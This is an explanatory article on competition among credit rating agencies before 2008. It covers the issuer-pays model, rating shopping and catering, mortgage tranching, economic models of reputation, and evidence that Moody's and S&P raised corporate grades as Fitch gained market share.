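# Competition among credit rating agencies and rating inflation before 2008

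## What credit ratings were, who paid for them and what failed

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, expressed as a grade on a fixed scale. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Investors use the grades to choose bonds, and regulators use them to limit the risks that banks, insurers and funds may take. Since the 1970s the large agencies have used the issuer-pays arrangement, in which the seller of a bond pays for the rating and investors read it for free.

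In 2007 and 2008 the agencies cut their grades on tens of thousands of securities built from mortgages and other loans, including many that had carried the highest grade. One explanation is that agencies competing for fees had allowed rating inflation, meaning grades higher than their own evidence or stated standards justified. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) describe a broad consensus among policymakers that more competition would instead improve ratings, but they consider the evidence for it thin.

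### The scale and the people who relied on it

S&P and Fitch rate debt on a scale from AAA down to D, which means the debt is already in default. Moody's uses slightly different letters. Most letter grades are divided into three by plus and minus signs, or by the numbers 1 to 3 at Moody's. Each step, such as from A- to A, is called a notch. The most important line for laws and contracts separates investment-grade bonds, rated BBB- or higher, from speculative-grade or junk bonds, rated BB+ or lower.

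| Credit quality | Moody's | S&P and Fitch | Moody's benchmark for expected loss over five years, per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Aaa | AAA | $16 |
| High | Aa1 to Aa3 | AA+ to AA- | $171 to $781 |
| Strong | A1 to A3 | A+ to A- | $1,436 to $4,015 |
| Adequate (lowest investment grade) | Baa1 to Baa3 | BBB+ to BBB- | $6,050 to $16,775 |
| Speculative | Ba1 to Ba3 | BB+ to BB- | $29,040 to $65,230 |
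| More speculative | B1 to B3 | B+ to B- | $88,660 to $148,775 |

The benchmarks come from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors lose in a default. A bond with a 2% chance of defaulting within five years and a 40% loss if it does has an expected loss of 0.8%, or $8,000 per $1 million. That is too high for Baa1 but within the $8,690 limit for Baa2. S&P looks only at the probability of default, but investors and regulators tended to treat the agencies' grades as equivalent.

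Regulators wrote the agencies' rating scale into law. In 1936 federal bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the agencies' published manuals classed as speculative. White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, argues that this gave private opinions the force of law and the agencies a guaranteed audience. Insurance regulators followed, and later rules covered pension funds and money market funds. Under a rule that US bank regulators adopted in 2001, a bank needed five times as much capital to hold a BBB mortgage security as to hold an AAA or AA one, and ten times as much to hold a BB one. A high rating was therefore worth money to a regulated buyer regardless of how informative it was, and some economists treat that demand as itself a cause of rating inflation.

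The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, made the system formal in 1975, when it tied the capital that brokers had to hold to the ratings of their bonds. It feared that brokers' demand for high ratings would inflate them, so it counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), a status it gave to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Any other agency had to ask for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against brokers who used its ratings. The staff examined an applicant's finances, personnel, procedures and independence from the companies it rated. But the most important test, according to the SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), was whether the main US users of ratings already considered the agency credible.

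Critics called this circular because an agency needed a following to win SEC recognition and needed that recognition to win a following. The SEC recognized only four more agencies before 2000, and by the end of that year mergers had brought the number back to the original three. Two specialist or foreign firms had joined them by 2005. A law that took effect in June 2007 set out a clearer application process but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Competition during the mortgage boom was therefore among three large firms, Moody's, S&P and Fitch. In 2000 each rated between 50% and 70% of new securities backed by home mortgages, most of which carried more than one rating. By 2007 Moody's and S&P each rated over 90%, and Fitch about 40%.

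Many pension funds and university endowments relied on ratings partly because they lacked the staff and data to analyse every bond they bought. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, said that buyers of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) generally could not see information on individual loans. The SEC found, however, that large mutual funds, pension funds and insurers typically did their own credit analysis and used ratings as one input among several.

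### From selling manuals to charging issuers

John Moody published his first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909 and sold the book to investors. Three competitors had copied him by 1924. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the agencies began charging issuers instead of investors. White says nobody has thoroughly explored why, but offers two likely reasons. The photocopier let investors share a manual that only one of them had bought. Issuers also needed ratings before banks and insurers would consider their bonds, so they had reason to pay. The SEC also mentions growing demand for deeper and more expensive analysis.

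The conflict of interest was visible at once, since an issuer could threaten to take its business to a more generous agency. When S&P began charging municipal borrowers in 1968, a *New York Times* reporter asked Brenton Harries, an S&P vice president, whether the fees might create a conflict, and he said they would not. S&P began charging corporate bond issuers in 1974, which later let economists compare its ratings before and after the change.

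The large agencies charged similar fees, which no regulator set. The fees depended on the type and size of the issue. Agencies charged for the initial rating and again each year, and gave discounts to frequent issuers. In 2008 S&P quoted corporate issuers up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for most transactions, or up to $425,000 on a $1 billion bond, with a minimum of $67,500. Moody's and Fitch told the SEC in 2002 that about 90% of their revenue from ratings and research came from issuers.

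The agencies replied to critics that no single client was worth risking their reputation for, and S&P said its largest client provided roughly 2% of its ratings revenue. This argument is fair for industrial companies, which borrow only occasionally, but weaker for the investment banks that arrange bond sales. A few of these banks handled a large share of all offerings, and the SEC noted that an agency might favour one bank's clients in the hope of future business.

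### Pools, tranches and subordination

Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn attribute the growth in the industry's profits mainly to structured finance. Structured finance securities are made by pooling loans or bonds and dividing the payments among classes of investors. For example, a bank moves a few thousand mortgages into a separate legal entity, which sells bonds and pays bondholders from the borrowers' payments. The bonds are called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) when the pool holds home mortgages and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) when it holds commercial property loans.

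The classes, or tranches, are paid in order. The senior tranche is paid first, and the lowest tranche takes the first losses. A tranche's subordination is the share of the pool that must be lost before that tranche loses anything.

Suppose a pool holds $1 billion of mortgages and an agency asks for 20% subordination beneath the AAA tranche. The AAA tranche is then $800 million, and its holders lose nothing until the pool's losses pass $200 million. If the agency accepts 15%, the AAA tranche grows to $850 million, and its holders are protected from only the first $150 million of losses. The issuer can now sell $50 million of notes as AAA that would otherwise have had a lower rating. If AAA notes pay one percentage point less interest than the notes they replace, the issuer saves $0.5 million a year. AAA investors bear more risk, although the loans and the rating are the same. If the pool lost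 $180 million, they would lose nothing under the first structure and $30 million under the second.

The size of the cushion needed depends on a forecast of the pool's losses. Moody's estimated the average loss from features of the loans, such as the size of each loan relative to the value of the house and the borrower's credit score, then put a probability distribution around that average. If *L* is the loss on the pool and *C* the cushion, the loss that reaches the tranche above is *L* − *C* when *L* exceeds *C*, and zero otherwise. Moody's averaged this loss over the whole distribution and compared the result with its schedule of ratings. An AAA tranche's rating depends almost entirely on the rare, very bad outcomes.

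Those outcomes depend on whether loans default together. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission illustrate this with two bonds, each with a one-half chance of default, and a senior claim that pays unless both default. The senior claim fails a quarter of the time if the defaults are independent, but half the time if the bonds always default together, which makes it no safer than either bond.

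A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool of bonds, loans or tranches of other securities. In the staff's typical example, a pool of BBB tranches from mortgage deals backs a CDO with 76% of its notes rated AAA. Moody's took the default rates for such a pool from the existing ratings of the bonds in it, so any error in those ratings carried over into the CDO's ratings.

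### How a bank obtained a structured rating

A bank arranging a structured deal could seek a better grade by redesigning the deal, whereas a company has to change its business. The bank sent the agencies data on the loan pool and a proposed structure, and their analysts gave preliminary views on how much subordination each grade would need. The bank could then adjust the loans or the tranches, or turn to a different agency. At Moody's, the lead analyst then took the deal to a committee of analysts and managers, which voted on the ratings and could depart from the model's result.

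Agencies did the early work on rating residential mortgage-backed securities unpaid, and typically collected a fee only if the bank chose them for the final rating, according to a June 2008 statement by New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, carried by Mondo Visione. The business magazine CFO called this a "free preview" from all the agencies. A bank that disliked the way talks were going "would just go to another rating agency", Cuomo said, as quoted in The New York Sun's *Cuomo, Wall Street Agree On Mortgage Debt Overhaul*. He was announcing a settlement with the agencies, and his remarks describe an incentive but don't show how often banks acted on it. An issuer of collateralized debt obligations could drop an agency it had already hired by paying a small contract-breaking fee, which kept the unwelcome rating from being published.

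This procedure allowed rating shopping, in which an issuer collects several opinions and publishes only the most favourable. Shopping pushes published grades up even if every rater is honest. The procedure also gave agencies a motive for rating catering, which means loosening their standards to win or keep business.

Moody's and S&P had a policy of rating essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, and they published the ratings even when the issuer refused to pay. A company could therefore add a Fitch rating but could not avoid being rated by the other two. Moody's and S&P could rate these bonds without the issuer's cooperation because public companies disclose their accounts, whereas the arranger of a mortgage deal could block a rating by withholding information about it. Becker and Milbourn report that the two agencies covered more than 99.95% of the corporate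 bonds that Fitch rated.

Critics told the SEC that agencies sometimes billed issuers for unsolicited ratings, which put the pressure on the issuer instead. But the policy of issuing unsolicited ratings is useful for research on competition. If Moody's and S&P raise their corporate grades when a competitor arrives, selective publication is very unlikely to be the reason. A rise in the published grades of structured securities, by contrast, could come from shopping, catering or both.

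### The downgrades and the losses

Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs backed largely by such securities. It gave Aaa ratings to 90% of the RMBS and 84% of the CDOs by value. National house prices began to fall in 2006 and were down 31% by early 2009. The first mass downgrade came on July 10, 2007, when Moody's cut 399 tranches of subprime RMBS issued the year before. Investors had already reacted by late February 2007, when an index based on the price of insuring BBB subprime tranches had dropped more than 30 points from its starting level of 100. That was nearly eight months before Moody's downgraded most comparable securities.

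The securities issued in 2006 fared as follows, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission:

| Original Moody's rating, 2006 issues | Share of tranches downgraded | Share that missed promised principal payments |
|---|---|---|
| RMBS, Aaa | about 80% | just under 10% |
| RMBS, Baa | over 90% | over 80% |
| CDOs of asset-backed securities, Aaa | over 90% | over 80% |
| CDOs of asset-backed securities, Baa | over 90% | over 90% |

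The agencies downgraded $2.5 trillion of RMBS and $564 billion of CDOs between January 2007 and the middle of 2010. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 structured tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them AAA. An earlier working-paper version gives more than 2,000 downgrades for November 2007 alone. The structured downgrades were also unusually deep, averaging 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, compared with 1.8 for corporate bonds in the recession and bankruptcies of 2000 to 2002.

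By January 2009 financial institutions around the world had announced $520 billion of write-downs, and CDOs of asset-backed securities accounted for $218 billion of that. Citigroup lost $34.1 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

These totals measure different things. The $2.5 trillion is the face value of securities that the agencies later downgraded, and most of the Aaa RMBS in it had not missed a principal payment. A write-down is a cut in the value a bank assigns to an asset in its accounts, and it can come long before any default. The Aaa CDOs are the clearest failure, because most of them did miss payments. But an honest agency that badly misjudged the housing market would have had similar results, so a count of downgrades cannot establish whether standards had slipped.

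### Three tests of rating quality

Economists usually judge whether ratings got worse in three ways, and Becker and Milbourn use all three. The most direct is to compare the level of ratings with the fundamentals behind them. If two companies have the same debts, profits and size, and the one rated later gets a higher grade, standards may have loosened. For a structured deal, researchers compare the size of the AAA tranche with the risk of the loans beneath it. This test can mislead because an agency may have had good reasons that are missing from the researchers' data. A shift in the level of ratings does harm even if professional investors recognize it, because a rule that permits investments rated "BBB- or better" still permits whatever now carries that grade.

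Market yields provide another check on ratings. Investors ask for more interest on riskier bonds, so informative ratings should line up closely with yields. This check works best where investors have information of their own. Buyers of mortgage securities often had little beyond the rating, and if they set prices by it, yields would match ratings whether or not the ratings were accurate.

The last test is whether lower-rated borrowers default more often. It comes closest to measuring what a rating is for, but it takes years, because defaults are rare and tend to bunch in recessions, and many corporate bonds get their first rating ten or twenty years before they mature. It can also miss inflation. An agency that moved every bond up by one notch would still rank them in the same order, and could do as well on this test as before.

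## Why competition between paid raters could lower or raise standards

The agencies told critics that no client was worth risking their reputation for. Whether that was true depends on what an agency gains by inflating a rating and what it stands to lose, and a new competitor changes both. Competition also gives issuers more opinions to shop among. Economists have modelled these effects and reached different conclusions about whether an extra rater helps.

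### A fee now against profits later

Let *F* be the extra fee that an agency earns by inflating a rating, *q* the probability that investors later find out, and *V* the future profit it would then lose. Honesty pays as long as

*F* < *q* × *V*

Suppose an agency earns an extra fee of 1 by inflating a rating, but has a 0.2 probability of being detected and losing future profit of 8. The expected loss from inflating is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is more than the fee, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a competitor takes half of the future business, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the fee, and inflating becomes more profitable.

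But entry can also change the other two terms. If price competition cuts the extra fee to 0.5, honest rating is again more profitable, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. If investors can compare the agency's ratings with the newcomer's and the probability of detection rises to 0.3, the expected loss is 1.2, and honest rating is more profitable even if the extra fee stays the same. Whether competition helps therefore depends on which term changes most.

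Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, apply the same reasoning to carelessness. Raters in their model report honestly but decide how much to spend on analysts, and better analysts catch more bad investments. A rater earns a fee only when it gives a good rating, so it loses a fee today when it catches a bad investment. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors never trust that rater again.

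Spending on accuracy is worthwhile only if *d* × *p* × *V* is greater than *f*, which is the earlier inequality with a discount for time. Here *f* is the fee for a good rating, *p* is the probability that a bad investment defaults, *V* is the value of keeping the rater's reputation, and *d* is the weight the rater puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro use a numerical example to show that competition can raise or lower the accuracy of ratings. Half of all investments are bad, and half of the bad ones default. A monopolist earns 3 for each good rating, and each of two competitors earns 1.5. The table gives the spending on analysts per rating and the share of bad investments an agency catches at each level of spending.

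| Weight on next period's profit | Monopolist | Each of two competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | spends 0.463, catches 68% | spends 0.334, catches 58% |
| 0.90 | spends 0.106, catches 33% | spends 0.142, catches 38% |

A monopoly rater has more future profit to protect than a competing one, but it also gives up a larger fee whenever it rejects a bad investment. Future profit matters more when the rater is patient, and the fee matters more when the rater is slightly less patient. Because such a small change can reverse whether monopoly or competition leads to higher standards, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro treat the effect of competition as an empirical question.

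Their result about booms is firmer. In a boom, fees are higher, bad investments default less often, and banks compete for the same analysts. When there is only one rater, each of these makes accuracy less worthwhile. The effect is strongest if the rater expects a recession to follow, because it then has less future business to protect, and weaker if booms tend to last. With two raters, higher fees and fewer defaults still lower accuracy, but a tight labour market could lower or raise it. This is because a tight labour market also makes the rival's ratings worse, and a rater that keeps its reputation while its rival loses its own becomes a monopolist.

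Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that reputation keeps a rater honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than complex products. A rater that earns most of its income from rating ordinary corporate bonds would endanger that income by inflating ratings on a few mortgage deals. Once complex products become a major source of income, the rater is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. It can repeatedly earn investors' trust with accurate ratings and then use that trust to sell inflated ones.

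The model of Mathis and colleagues has only one rater, so it produces rating inflation without competition. It fits the history of Moody's, whose growth before 2007 came mainly from structured finance. As support, they report that, other things equal, the share of subprime RMBS rated AAA by the three main agencies rose over the eight years before their article. That rise would also fit a model in which the three agencies competed for market share.

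All these arguments assume that investors eventually punish a bad rater. Regulation weakened that threat by guaranteeing demand for the recognized agencies' ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro accept that the agencies' protected position complicates their account, and suggest that punishment could come from harsher regulation or from the collapse of a whole market, as happened in structured finance.

### Shopping when every rater is honest

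Rating shopping can inflate published grades even when each rater is right on average. Suppose that raters' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. An issuer that asks one rater and publishes the rating gets the right grade on average. If it asks two and publishes the higher rating, the published grade is about 0.56 notches too high on average. If it publishes the highest of three ratings, the average error is about 0.85 notches, and with four it is about 1.03.

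Many mortgage deals carried more than one rating, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If an issuer collects three ratings and publishes the two highest, their average is still about 0.42 notches too high.

The bias is smaller when the raters disagree less. If the standard deviation of their errors is only a fifth of a notch, the higher of two ratings is about 0.11 notches too high on average. The bias also shrinks when the raters use much the same data and models. If this gives their errors a correlation of 0.75, the original bias of 0.56 notches halves to 0.28.

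Skreta and Veldkamp use this dependence on disagreement to explain the timing of rating inflation. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis, so the conflict of interest could not by itself explain the recent change. In their 2009 model, the trigger is growing complexity. Raters largely agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by seeking several ratings. Raters disagree more about a complicated security, so the same freedom to choose among them produces a larger bias.

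The calculation also assumes that extra opinions are cheap, as the agencies' free previews of mortgage deals were, and that investors take the published grade at face value. The assumption about investors is more controversial and causes much of the disagreement between the models.

### A model with catering and shopping

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, put dishonest raters, selective issuers and trusting investors into one model. An investment is good or bad with equal probability. Good investments never default, and bad ones sometimes do. Each rater privately receives a signal about the investment that is usually right. The participants then move in this order:

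1. Each rater posts a fee.
2. It receives its signal and proposes a rating of "good" or "bad".
3. The issuer sees the proposed ratings, pays for any that it wants to publish, and sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors see the price and the published ratings, and decide how much to buy.
5. The investment pays out or defaults.

Some investors are trusting and believe any rating they see. If they see none, they still think the investment has an even chance of being good. Bolton and colleagues have in mind pension fund managers whose pay depends little on how their investments turn out. The other investors are sophisticated and understand everyone's incentives, though they can't see the raters' signals. Every investor would buy one unit of an investment known to be bad if the price were low enough, but would buy a second unit only if the investment was probably good.

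No issuer pays for a "bad" rating, since it can only lower the price. A rater with a bad signal therefore earns no fee by reporting it truthfully. If it reports "good", it collects the fee but risks losing its future profit in a default. It inflates when the fee exceeds that future profit multiplied by the probability of being caught, as in the first inequality. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the rater lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". In practice an agency can blame an inflated rating on a bad forecast, which lowers the chance of punishment and makes inflation more attractive.

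When a rater always reports "good", sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and refuse to pay a high price. The issuer then sells only to trusting investors, and the rater's fee comes out of what they overpay. When there are more of these investors, the maximum fee is higher and the rater is more tempted to inflate its ratings.

Their most surprising result is that two truthful raters can be worse than one. Suppose half of investments are good and each rater's signal is independently right 80% of the time. With one rater, a bad investment gets a good rating 20% of the time, and an investment with a good rating has an 80% chance of being good. With two, a bad investment gets at least one good rating 36% of the time.

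The two raters disagree about 32% of investments. In these cases, the issuer publishes the good rating and leaves out the bad one. Trusting investors believe the investment has an 80% chance of being good, but the two ratings cancel out and the true chance is 50%. They buy two units at too high a price. Sophisticated investors work out that the missing rating must be bad and don't buy, though they would have bought one unit at a fair price. The second rater's information could have improved everyone's decisions, but trusting investors never see it.

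Bolton and colleagues measure efficiency by the total gains of issuers, raters and investors, valued as a sophisticated investor would value them. A truthful monopoly is always more efficient than a truthful duopoly under their assumptions, which include a minimum share of trusting investors. Without trusting investors, issuers would have no reason to shop for ratings. If the raters inflate, a monopoly and a duopoly are equally inefficient, and the market would do better without raters.

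Competition helps in one case, when two competing raters would stay honest but a monopolist would inflate its ratings. This can happen because a second good rating adds little to the price of an investment, so neither rater can charge much for it. It requires that few investors take ratings at face value and that competition lowers the fee more than it lowers future profit.

However, future profit consists of future fees, and Bolton and colleagues add a second period to their model to account for this. Competition then cuts fees and future profit in the same proportion, and a monopolist and two competitors inflate ratings under the same condition. In the earlier example, if future profit falls from 8 to 4 and the extra fee from 1 to 0.5, the agency stays honest. Monopoly is still better in the model, but only because it leaves issuers less room to shop for ratings. Their case against competition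 therefore rests mainly on issuers shopping among honest ratings, and much less on competition making raters dishonest. Their model also has only two periods, and raters always inflate in the last one. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model has no last period, and in it competition can make ratings more or less accurate.

Bolton and colleagues also predict more rating inflation in booms. When defaults are rare, investors check less, so more of them behave like trusting investors, and raters are less likely to get caught. Raters also earn more fees because there are more deals. An issuer that brings a lot of business is likewise harder to refuse because it pays more in fees. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime RMBS deals and 11 arrangers for 92% of CDOs backed by subprime debt.

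In an extension, the issuer can respond to a bad rating by splitting the investment into tranches and making the senior one just safe enough to qualify as good. Trusting investors then overpay for it. The loss to the market is the same with one rater or two. A monopolist rater takes the whole gain through its fee, but competition between two raters drives their fees to zero, so the issuer keeps the gain.

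Their remedy is to make issuers pay upfront, whatever the rating, so that a rater gains nothing by reporting "good". Raters would also have to publish every rating an issuer requested, so that issuers could not hide unfavourable ones. In the model, the two rules together give the best outcome that the raters' accuracy allows. Cuomo's 2008 settlement with the agencies required upfront payment for initial analysis but did not stop issuers from keeping bad ratings unpublished. Pagano and Volpin (2009), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, also consider combining upfront fees with a ban on shopping, but they prefer that investors pay and that everyone have free access to data on the underlying loans.

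If a rater is paid upfront and nobody can observe how hard it works, it has no reason to do the analysis. Issuers would expect this and stop hiring raters, so Bolton and colleagues want a regulator to enforce minimum analytical standards. Compulsory disclosure also has a weakness, because an issuer can sound out several agencies informally before formally requesting a rating.

### How rivals and disclosure could raise standards

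Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) gives a reason to think competition could raise standards. It starts from Bengt Holmström's argument about a monopolist. If the firm always works hard, its customers eventually become so sure of its quality that they blame any failure on bad luck. The firm can then slack off without losing revenue, so customers can't count on it to keep working hard.

Competition breaks this cycle because a customer can leave even a firm with an excellent reputation after one bad experience, if a rival's reputation is now slightly better. In the outcome that Hörner studies, customers leave as soon as a firm disappoints them. Firms that can provide high quality therefore always try to do so, although some go out of business through bad luck.

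Competition may reduce an agency's future profit but put more of it at risk if the agency is caught inflating ratings. Suppose a monopolist expects a future profit of 8 but would lose only half of it in a scandal, because investors have no alternative. If the probability of detection is 0.2, its expected loss is 0.8, so it accepts an extra fee of 1 to inflate a rating. A competitor that expects a profit of only 6 but would lose all of it has an expected loss of 1.2, so it would refuse the same fee.

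In Hörner's argument, customers pay for the product and experience its quality themselves, as people do with a mechanic or an airline. When issuers pay for ratings, the dissatisfied customer who switches raters is usually an issuer that wanted a higher grade. Investors can punish a rater only indirectly, by paying less for the bonds it has rated, and they may wait years for evidence that its ratings were wrong. Hörner's argument therefore supports competition much more clearly when investors pay the raters than when issuers do.

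Investors could also protect themselves from shopping if they knew which ratings an issuer had obtained. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, model an issuer that buys ratings one after another and chooses which to disclose to investors, all of whom are rational. If investors know that a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose it, because investors would treat nondisclosure as bad news. The issuer can disclose selectively only when its contacts with agencies are hidden, because investors then suspect that an unpublished rating exists but can't be sure.

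Hidden contacts do harm even if investors allow for the average bias. In the earlier example of raters with errors of one notch, if half of all issuers publish the only rating they obtained and the other half publish the better of two, the average bias is 0.28 notches. Investors who deduct 0.28 from every grade are right on average, but they undervalue the first group's bonds by 0.28 notches and overvalue the second group's by the same amount. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, too, investors price the bias correctly, but selective disclosure makes ratings less informative, and money goes to the wrong projects.

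Before 2008, investors in the structured market could not see which rating agencies an issuer had contacted but not hired. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, who acknowledged that there was a lot of shopping and said, "What the market doesn't know is who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired." If Sangiorgi and Spatt are right, a register of such contacts would achieve much of what compulsory disclosure would, without requiring fewer raters.

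Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic about the issuer-pays arrangement itself. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound, although issuers can still distort what investors learn by withholding some ratings. They focus instead on regulators' reliance on ratings. Opp, Opp and Harris (2010) likewise find that rules tied to ratings can lead agencies to sell inflated ones.

### What the models predict

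The theories differ most clearly over whether the rater or the issuer causes the inflation.

| Evidence to look for | If raters cater to issuers | If issuers shop among honest raters |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own analysis | Supports a lower grade than the one it published | Supports the published grade |
| Corporate bonds that Moody's and S&P rate in any case, after a competitor enters | Grades can rise | Grades hardly change |
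| Securities that are hard to rate | More inflation, because investors can't easily blame the rater for a failure | More inflation, because raters disagree more |
| Bonds with two ratings, compared with bonds that have one | No safer, and possibly riskier | Safer |

If raters were careless in the way Bar-Isaac and Shapiro model, their published grades would match their analysis, but the analysis would be poor, especially in booms. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also predict that when one agency improves the quality of its ratings, its competitors lower theirs, because a stronger rival is less likely to collapse and leave them the market. They knew of no test of this prediction, but suggested looking at how S&P responded when Moody's moved to a finer rating scale.

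Corporate bonds offer a cleaner test of catering than structured securities do, though their issuers may still shop for ratings. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, finds signs of shopping, especially for complex bonds and bonds with only one rating. Issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Researchers studying corporate ratings therefore need to check whether and when each rating appeared.

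Yields can show whether investors are as trusting as Bolton and colleagues assume. Trusting investors will pay the same for two bonds with the same grade, even if one issuer has hidden a worse rating. Rational investors, as in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, will demand a higher yield on bonds whose ratings are probably biased. Kronlund finds that bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to default, and that buyers demanded higher yields on them. This supports Sangiorgi and Spatt's model for corporate bonds, but it may not apply to mortgage securities, whose buyers had much less information of their own.

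The prediction about bonds with two ratings follows from how each theory treats disagreement between agencies. Suppose one agency requires 15% subordination beneath a AAA tranche and another requires 20%. Under pure shopping, the issuer publishes only the first agency's rating. Deals with two AAA ratings are therefore those that both agencies honestly considered safe, so they should default less often than deals with only one.

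Under catering, the stricter agency lowers its demand to 15% to avoid losing the fee. The disputed deal then has two AAA ratings, but investors learn nothing about its safety from the second. If investors pay more for deals with two ratings, they may overpay most for those on which an agency lowered its demand. Bolton and colleagues found the early evidence on structured securities mixed. Comparisons by number of ratings are also harder to interpret when three agencies compete, because a deal with two ratings may have a third, lower one that the issuer never published.

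## Fitch's entry into corporate bond ratings

During the late 1990s Fitch grew from a minor rater of US corporate bonds into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Becker and Milbourn found that the two larger agencies gave higher grades where Fitch became a stronger competitor. Issuers could hardly have caused this by hiding unfavourable ratings, since both agencies rated nearly every US corporate bond anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no such relation after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

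### How Fitch grew

Fitch dates from 1913, but it was much smaller than Moody's and S&P until 1989, when a new management team recapitalized it. In 1997 it merged with IBCA, a London agency that specialized in rating financial institutions. Nancy Stroker, a Fitch managing director, later told Congress that the merger was the first step towards a global agency that could compete with Moody's and S&P in every part of the market. In 2000 Fitch bought two more competitors, Duff & Phelps Credit Rating and Thomson BankWatch.

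Becker and Milbourn measure Fitch's market share as its fraction of the bond ratings that the three agencies issued in an industry. In the median industry, this share rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. A third is high on this measure because Fitch would have that share if all three agencies rated the same number of bonds. *Information Opacity and Fitch Bond Ratings* describes a larger rise, from about 10% in the mid-1990s to almost 50%, but that figure may be the share of bonds with a Fitch rating.

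Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others:

| Industry | Fitch's average share, 1995–2000 | Fitch's average share, 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate and rental | 17% | 42% |
| Construction | 8% | 28% |
| Retail of vehicles, furniture, electronics, food and fuel | 9% | 28% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36% |
| Utilities | 29% | 34% |
| Air, water, truck and pipeline transport | 12% | 15% |

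This unevenness makes a test possible. If competition makes agencies more generous, Moody's and S&P should have raised their grades for real estate companies, where Fitch gained 25 percentage points, relative to transport companies, where it gained three. Comparing ratings before and after Fitch's growth would be much less useful, because recessions and other events also changed ratings over those years.

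### Higher grades where Fitch was stronger

Becker and Milbourn applied this comparison to 24 industries from 1995 to 2006. In simplified form, they estimated

rating = *b* × Fitch's share + industry effect + year effect + other controls

The industry effect removes permanent differences between industries, such as the steadier income of utilities. The year effect removes anything that moved ratings in all industries at once. The key number, *b*, measures how much the established agencies' ratings rose with Fitch's share.

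For S&P's ratings of whole companies, *b* was 1.325. Fitch's share had a standard deviation of 0.142 across industries and years, and a rise of that size went with ratings about 0.19 notches higher (1.325 × 0.142), equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for roughly one company in five. Becker and Milbourn then compared each company only with itself at other times and added 18 controls for its size, profits and debts. The estimate fell to 0.11 notches, or one company in nine. It was also less certain, with a 5–10% probability that chance alone would produce a result this strong.

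For individual bonds, the same rise in Fitch's share was associated with ratings only 0.06 notches higher, equivalent to one bond in 17 being rated a notch higher. This figure is probably smaller partly because the regression holds the bond's previous rating constant, which leaves out any inflation already in that rating. The result also depends on how much weight each industry gets. When Becker and Milbourn averaged the bond ratings in each industry and year and weighted the averages equally, the effect was about 0.3 notches. With medians, it was about 0.7. They suggest that competition may matter more in industries with few bonds.

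These changes are modest for most issuers. If Fitch's share rises from 10% to 33%, the estimate of 1.325 implies that the average company's rating increases by about 0.3 notches. But one notch matters a great deal to a company rated BB+, because it would raise the company to investment grade.

Becker and Milbourn also expected competition to raise the ratings of heavily indebted companies most, because these companies have more to gain from a better rating. They compared companies in the same industry and year and found that a one standard deviation rise in Fitch's market share was associated with ratings rising about 0.23 notches more for companies with above-median debt than for others. This is some of their best evidence for catering, because factors that affected all companies in an industry equally in a given year cannot explain the difference.

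### Weaker links with yields and defaults

Becker and Milbourn then checked whether ratings still distinguished safe bonds from risky ones, starting with the prices in about 111,000 bond trades by insurance companies.

Better-rated bonds had lower yields, but the relationship was weaker where Fitch had a larger share. A rating one notch higher went with a yield about 0.47 percentage points lower at the 25th percentile of Fitch's share and about 0.33 points lower at the 75th. After other controls, ratings explained 8% of the remaining variation in yields in the half of the sample with more competition, compared with 14% in the other half. The pattern was similar for investment-grade bonds, junk bonds and newly issued bonds.

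Their best-known result is that speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was at the 25th percentile (13%), but only 2.2 times as likely when it was at the 75th percentile (31%).

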